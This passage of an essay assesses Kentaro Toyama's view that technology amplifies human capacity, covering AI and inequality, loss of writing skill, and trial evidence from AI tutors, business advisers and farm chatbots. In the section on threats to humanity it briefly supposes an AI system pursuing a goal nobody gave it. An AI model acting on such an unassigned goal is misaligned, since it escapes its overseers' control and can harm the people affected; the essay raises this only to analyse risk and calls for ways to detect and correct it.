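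He has been much less specific about what those rules should require, beyond protecting consumers and employees while leaving room for innovation. His own thesis also suggests that a law achieves little if the regulator lacks the will or skill to enforce it.

### Inequality and taxes

In the same podcast, Toyama called widening inequality a "direct corollary" of amplification. He expected AI to worsen inequality because more people would have no skill that an employer would pay for, while those with capital could hire machines.

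His remedy was very progressive taxation, which he called "absolutely necessary" though politically difficult. He pointed out that the top American income tax rate had at one point exceeded 90% in the decades after the Second World War, compared with less than 40% today. He described higher taxes on the rich as practice for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. He did not think a basic income would solve every problem, but he wanted people to consider it seriously if machines come to do much of the work.

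Toyama thought the political will for reform might come from people with "expensive college degrees", who would revolt once they started losing their livelihoods. He had heard rich entrepreneurs worry privately about mobs with pitchforks. He thought reform would probably follow a crisis, as he believed it had after the extreme inequality of the 1920s, but that a thoughtful society could avoid the worst.

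Amplification gives a reason to doubt this. Mid-twentieth-century workers could strike because factories needed them. If AI amplifies its owners' influence and employers no longer need the professionals, the professionals may lose much of their bargaining power before they are angry enough to use it.

### What people ought to do for themselves

By March 2026 Toyama was emphasising a different kind of harm. In *Are we doomed by AI?*, a profile for the University of Michigan, Hindi (2026) writes that for Toyama, AI is a moral question that forces people to consider what they value and what they would give up for convenience. The phrase "moral question" is Hindi's, but Toyama's quoted remarks support it. Leaving aside "rogue AI-type scenarios", he said, the worst aspect of AI is that people fail to realise that "getting everything we want is not a good thing". He gave the example of having ChatGPT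 write first drafts that people ought to write themselves, and said that "we lose something in not doing it ourselves".

Toyama's 2023 essay describes employers taking work away from people who want to keep it, whereas here people give it up willingly and may be quite happy with the result. Parker had already warned in the 2023 panel article that AI could speed up the loss of writing skills, while Toyama's part of that article was about jobs.

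The amplification thesis doesn't predict this loss. It treats capacity as something people bring to a technology, but here using the technology reduces that capacity. Suppose a student can write at level 10, and an AI tool doubles the result to 20. If the student's own ability falls to 6 after two years of relying on the tool, the result with the tool is 12. That is still better than the original 10, so the student may not notice the loss until the tool is unavailable. With a more powerful tool, a larger loss can go unnoticed. If the tool multiplies ability by ten, the result stays above 10 until the student has lost nine-tenths of the original skill.

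Toyama gave no measurements of such a loss in the profile, and it presumably depends on how people use AI. A student who writes a draft and then asks a chatbot to criticise it may well improve. But his objection is partly moral, so test scores alone would not settle it. He spoke of "the things that we ought to be writing ourselves", which implies that people may reasonably leave other things to a machine. A love letter probably belongs in the first group and a parking appeal in the second, but he gave no general rule for telling them apart.

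Toyama's teaching gives some idea of where he draws the line on AI use. In some courses he bans laptops and phones, gives quizzes on paper and emphasises discussion. He told The Curious Advantage that he had "gone back to blue books", the thin notebooks in which American students write exams by hand. He also thought it helpful for students to learn to use AI, and still let them write some assignments with it. They have to say how they used it and take responsibility for everything they submit, and he treats undisclosed use much like plagiarism.

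Toyama's advice for living with AI is for each person to work on "becoming a better version of ourselves", which is close to the intrinsic growth he recommended in *Geek Heresy*. He follows this advice to some extent, since he still uses a flip phone and values time away from digital devices.

But his earlier arguments help show the limits of personal restraint. An office worker whose colleagues all draft with AI can't easily refuse to use it, for the same reason that one AI company can't easily slow down alone. His classroom ban avoids this problem because it applies to every student.

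### The threat to humanity

In September 2026 the Michigan public radio station WEMU interviewed Toyama about AI researchers' fears that AI could end humanity, which the physicist Stephen Hawking had shared. According to the headline of the interview, MacGregor's *W.K. Kellogg Professor at University of Michigan says AI threat ...* (2026), he calls the danger "legitimate". The word implies that people should take the threat seriously, but not that it is likely. The subject was much more prominent than in Hindi's profile six months earlier, where he mentioned rogue AI only to set it aside.

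Toyama explained most clearly how AI could go beyond amplification in the 2025 podcast. The amplification thesis assumes that only human beings have agency, the ability to form intentions and act on them, and that people attribute intentions only to one another. Toyama said that people might start to treat AI as an agent, or give it a lot of decision-making power, and then "some of it will not just be amplification". He expected this to happen gradually, and AI to remain mostly an amplifier until then.

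The thesis therefore covers dangers such as a criminal using AI to plan an attack, where the technology amplifies a bad human intention. It doesn't cover an AI system that pursues a goal nobody gave it, because there is no human intention to amplify. Toyama's 2023 advice not to seek solutions in technology itself is less convincing for this second danger. Laws could still stop companies from building or releasing such a system, but engineers would also need technical ways to detect and correct the wrong goal.

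Fear of rogue AI also depends on how capable the machines become. Toyama said in 2025 that AI could not yet match careful human reasoning, but that the solution was probably "just a few tweaks" away. He noted that evolution took billions of years to produce something like current AI and then, at most, a couple of million to add logical thought. This argument is weak because how long a step took evolution is a poor guide to how hard it is for engineers. But his guess that AI would soon reason much better has held up well.

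Toyama does not think machines have to be conscious to cause these problems. He is "fairly convinced" that digital AI will never have feelings or experiences, though he admits nobody can prove whether anything is conscious. He thinks the most powerful supercomputer is no more conscious than his pocket calculator. He worries that people will treat machines as conscious anyway, as some already do with digital boyfriends and girlfriends. Treating machines this way could undermine one of the assumptions behind amplification, even if AI never has intentions.

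## Do AI-for-good projects bear out his lessons?

Researchers who build AI for social good were citing Toyama before generative AI arrived. In *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020), Shi, Wang and Fang surveyed 1,176 papers from 2008 to 2019, when the yearly number rose from 18 to 246. Most papers reported only experiments on existing data. Very few described a field test, and even fewer a tool that an organisation used routinely. Shi and colleagues urged the field to learn from ICT4D and cited *Geek Heresy* for the lesson that technology amplifies human forces but does not create them.

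Their success stories fit this lesson, because AI made existing work more efficient. Without it, rangers would still patrol against poachers, New York's bike-share company would still move bikes between docks, and Flint would still replace its contaminated water pipes. But this argument works backward from each success to an institution behind it, a weakness it shares with Toyama's own accounts.

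Another of their examples fits his argument less well. Kidney exchanges use algorithms to match patients with compatible donors. Transplant centres preferred to arrange easy matches in-house, so they tended to send only the difficult cases to the national exchange. Computer scientists responded by designing rules that give centres a reason to list everyone. Toyama would rightly say that the centres' intent was the obstacle, but the computer scientists were trying to change that intent through better design.

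### Why so few projects last

Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, asked researchers why their projects stalled. In 2025 they interviewed 26 people, mostly academics in rich countries, about 33 projects, and added five projects of their own. They grouped the obstacles into structural and organisational problems, communication, collaboration, and day-to-day operations.

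Toyama would recognise many of the difficulties on the partners' side. Researchers trained charities' volunteers to use a tool, but volunteers came and went. One team spent months on a project before its partner realised that it had never collected the data the project needed. Another team gave conservation groups grants to hire people to maintain its software, but the groups still could not maintain it. In one wildlife project a senior official was enthusiastic, but the rangers told the researchers, "We don't need AI," and said they needed better shoes and guns.

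Other obstacles came from the universities. A PhD student who spends months getting a tool to work for a charity may not get a paper out of it, and there may be nobody to maintain the tool after the student graduates. Toyama mostly blamed his own failed projects on the limits of local people and institutions, but in these cases the university often lacked the intent to keep a project going, even if its partner wanted to.

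The partners give similar accounts. For *Come to us first* (2024), Lin, Karusala and colleagues interviewed 16 people from non-profits, government services and international organisations about 14 AI projects. Many had expected a working tool, but only two projects had reached deployment. Some were still under way, so the other 12 can't all be counted as failures. Interviews can explain why people think a project stalled, but researchers would need trials that measure capacity beforehand to show whether the same tool does more good when the people using it are more capable.

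### A tutor led by teachers, and one left to students

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 maths classes at 12 schools. Researchers randomly assigned half of the classes to use Gemini, Google's AI model, in a mode that guides students towards an answer. Teachers were to use it in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, about 12 hours in all. They set the goals, wrote opening prompts, put students in pairs and led a discussion afterwards.

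Students in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a median student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Stronger students benefited more, by an extra 0.195 standard deviations for each standard deviation in starting score. If that relationship is linear, the benefit was about 0.06 standard deviations for a student who started one standard deviation below average and about 0.45 for a student who started one above.

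Toyama's thesis predicts this pattern for individuals. Every school had trained teachers, devices and its own field monitor, who charged the tablets and dealt with technical faults, so the result doesn't show that well-run schools gain more than badly run ones. A national programme would probably have to do without the monitors, which is Toyama's usual worry about pilots.

Google and Fab AI write that the intervention was "not a technological fix" and that the teachers' work was as essential as Gemini. Toyama would surely agree. But no class used Gemini without a teacher, so the trial can't measure how much the teachers contributed. The comparison classes had ordinary lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the devices or from working in pairs.

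In Tennessee, students had much more choice about whether to use the AI. For *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) ran a two-year trial in 18 middle schools. They randomly assigned whole grades to use Khan Academy, an online learning platform, in existing remedial maths sessions. The platform included Khanmigo, an AI tutor that asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. Control grades had their usual remedial lessons, which in most schools also involved some maths software.

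Assignment to the programme raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Sal Khan, the platform's founder, emphasises 0.14, the implied effect of a full year of active participation, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. Either way, Oreopoulos and Low point out that the gains resemble those from Khan Academy without AI. The programme may still be good value at about $15 per student per year, but the AI tutor was probably not the main reason.

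Nearly all the students whose messages the researchers could analyse tried Khanmigo, but few used it regularly. The median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but the researchers detected no change in how often students wrote to it. The issue, Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news outlet, is that most students don't use the chatbot as a good tutor.

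This low use supports Toyama's emphasis on motivation. The results by ability do not clearly support him, because Oreopoulos and Low found no significant difference in benefit between students with higher and lower starting scores. This is only weak evidence against him, since nearly all the students started below grade level and the trial could rule out only large differences.

The teachers may not explain the larger gain in Sierra Leone, where they built the tutor into the lesson. The trials also differed in country, product, test and length, and nine weeks is short enough for novelty to matter. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal better isolate the effect of human support in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*. All 83 of the Indian government boarding schools they studied had Khan Academy, and they tested whether more structured support would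 increase its use and students' learning. They found that the support produced large learning gains. The experiment did not involve an AI tutor, but it supports Toyama's claim that help with using a technology can matter as much as having it.

But adding people does not always help. Oreopoulos and Low cite a study of an American reading platform in which human tutors encouraged children to use the software more, but the children's reading did not improve.

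### Business advice in Kenya

The strongest support for Toyama comes from a trial with small businesses. Otis and colleagues gave a randomly chosen half of a group of Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser built on GPT-4, and reported the results in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. According to Columbia Business School, the 640 participants ran businesses such as farms, restaurants and clothing shops. Those given the adviser used it through WhatsApp, while the control group received standard business guides.

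After about two and a half months, the adviser had made no statistically significant difference on average. But businesses that had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with it, while those that had been doing well did over 15% better. If a weak business would have earned $100 without the adviser and a strong one $300, they would earn about $90 and $345 with it, so the strong business would earn nearly four times as much as the weak one instead of three. This appears to be a case of what Toyama claimed, that technology makes the rich proportionately richer.

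The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but used it differently. Weaker entrepreneurs were more likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which cost them money without solving the underlying problem. Stronger ones used their own judgement to choose advice that suited their business.

As with Warschauer's struggling schools, simple multiplication can't explain the losses. Toyama's thesis needs the added claim that advice can harm users who can't tell good advice from bad. Past performance is also an imperfect measure of ability, since a shop may do well because of its location or its owner's savings.

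### When weaker workers gain most

Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved most, while the best agents gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly.

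This was a staggered introduction rather than a randomised trial, but Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment with a similar result. AI gave human tutors suggestions during lessons, and students' mastery of topics rose by four percentage points, with the largest gains among those taught by the least experienced tutors.

A working institution may explain part of the difference. The support company had already hired and trained its agents, brought them customers and given them a reason to do the job well, while the Kenyan entrepreneurs had to find their own customers and bear their own losses. Toyama could therefore argue that AI amplified a capable company, even though it narrowed the gap between the company's stronger and weaker workers.

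That defence lets the relevant capacity belong to the worker in one case and the employer in another. Unless someone says beforehand which one counts, the thesis can fit any result. An institution is also not enough to make the weak catch up. The students in Sierra Leone had teachers, lessons and technical support, and the strongest still gained most.

The kind of task probably matters too. A support agent can help a customer by passing on a good suggested reply, even without fully understanding it. But a student can't learn algebra by copying answers, which is why both maths tutors withheld them, and a business owner has to decide whether advice fits the business. AI seems most likely to narrow gaps when it can do the difficult part of a job and an organisation has already arranged the rest.

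### Farmer.Chat

Digital Green, the farm-video non-profit, now has its own AI adviser, Farmer.Chat, which answers farmers' questions in local languages. In a 2024 paper, *Farmer.Chat*, Namita Singh and colleagues reported that the adviser had reached over 15,000 farmers in four countries and answered over 300,000 questions. That averages about 20 questions per farmer, which suggests that many found it worth returning to.

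Singh and colleagues evaluated the chatbot mainly through usage records, the quality of its answers and user feedback. None of these shows whether harvests or incomes rose, and Toyama has long warned against treating heavy use as proof of benefit. The study also did not compare the chatbot with an ordinary visit from an adviser.

Farmer.Chat still depends on agricultural experts to supply and check the information behind its answers, and, as with Digital Green's videos, extension workers are among its users. The chatbot may help an extension worker advise on more crops and answer more questions, much as an AI assistant can help an inexperienced support agent handle more problems. A farmer who uses it alone is in a position closer to that of the Kenyan entrepreneurs.

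Weather forecasts provide better evidence that AI can help farmers directly. The World Bank's 2026 World Development Report, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, describes an AI forecasting system in the Indian state of Telangana. In response to its forecasts, some smallholders spent up to a third more on their farms, while others saved as much as $560 net. Toyama had predicted that AI would do little directly for poor smallholders, but these farmers evidently had the means to act on a forecast. The figures are upper limits rather than averages, so they don't refute him, but they suggest that a lack of information is sometimes what holds farmers back.

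### Can AI supply the missing capacity?

The strongest objection to Toyama is that AI differs from the PCs and phones he studied. A PC in a village clinic provided no medical expertise, but if an AI system can read an X-ray or plan a lesson, it may supply the capacity that he said technology could not.

The World Bank emphasises this possibility. Poor countries have too few doctors, teachers and agricultural experts, and training more can take generations. AI could let a less specialised health worker screen medical images that would otherwise need a specialist. In education, Oreopoulos and Low note in their review of earlier maths software that effects were larger where it replaced especially weak teaching. This counts against the view that technology helps most where teaching is already good.

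Toyama's notion of capacity combines things that AI affects very differently. Suppose a clinic's results are its staff's skill multiplied by its ability to act on what they know. That ability depends on things like drugs, honest managers and patients who come back. Suppose also that AI adds 5 points of skill everywhere.

| | Skill | Ability to act | Results before | Results with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
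| Well-run hospital with experts | 8 | 8 | 64 | 104 |
| Well-run clinic without experts | 2 | 8 | 16 | 56 |
| Badly run clinic without experts | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

The well-run clinic's results rise from a quarter of the hospital's to more than half. It gains 40 points, while the badly run clinic gains only 5 from the same AI. So AI could replace missing skill and still amplify differences between institutions. Toyama would then be wrong about the shortage of experts but right about where money for technology does the most good.

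Even capable AI tools do not always work well in a new country. The World Bank cites a medical AI tool in Nigeria that recommended far too many laboratory tests because its training data came from high-income countries. Local data and better engineering can probably solve this problem. The adviser in the Kenyan trial used GPT-4, a model from 2023, and newer models are far more capable. One that examined a shop's accounts before recommending anything might supply some of the judgement that the weaker owners lacked.

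Motivation is harder to supply. The Tennessee students ignored a tutor that was always available. Technology can sometimes motivate students, though. Teachers in Sierra Leone reported that students rushed to class for the Gemini sessions and asked for more time. But Google and Fab AI suspect that low motivation and weak reading and digital skills are the main reasons why weaker students gained less. A more capable model would not necessarily close that gap.

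Trust takes time and depends on how people behave. One researcher told Majumdar and colleagues that partner organisations are wary because they feel "you just come and get a paper, and then you're gone". Good design can help. One team in the same study built an elaborate set of controls because its partner was nervous. The partner no longer needed most of the controls once it trusted the system, but the team believed the partner would never have adopted the system without them.

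Honest government is the hardest thing for AI to replace. In Ukraine, Transparency International uses machine learning to find suspicious patterns in public contracts and direct citizens' complaints to law enforcement. Few citizens have the skill to find such patterns themselves, and publicity alone may deter some officials. But prosecutors still have to act on the complaints. If they are corrupt themselves, they can ignore the additional cases that a more accurate system finds.

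The World Bank shares Toyama's caution but is much more optimistic. It argues that countries should adapt AI to local languages, laws and needs rather than just import it. In its summary of the *World Development Report 2026*, it says that "analog foundations", such as reliable electricity and strong education systems, "arguably matter even more" than computing power and shared data. Conditions in Sub-Saharan Africa support this view. Nearly nine in ten of the region's 10-year-olds can't read a simple text. Voice tools may help people who can't read, but they don't fix the lack of reliable electricity in nearly a third of the region's rural schools.

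The Bank also admits that definitive evidence of AI improving public services at scale is hard to find. It still urges countries to start now, and believes AI could achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century. Toyama's rule is to invest first in whatever is most lacking. By that rule, it may now make sense to buy AI for a clinic that has drugs and honest managers but no specialist, while a clinic whose drugs go missing still needs fixing first.
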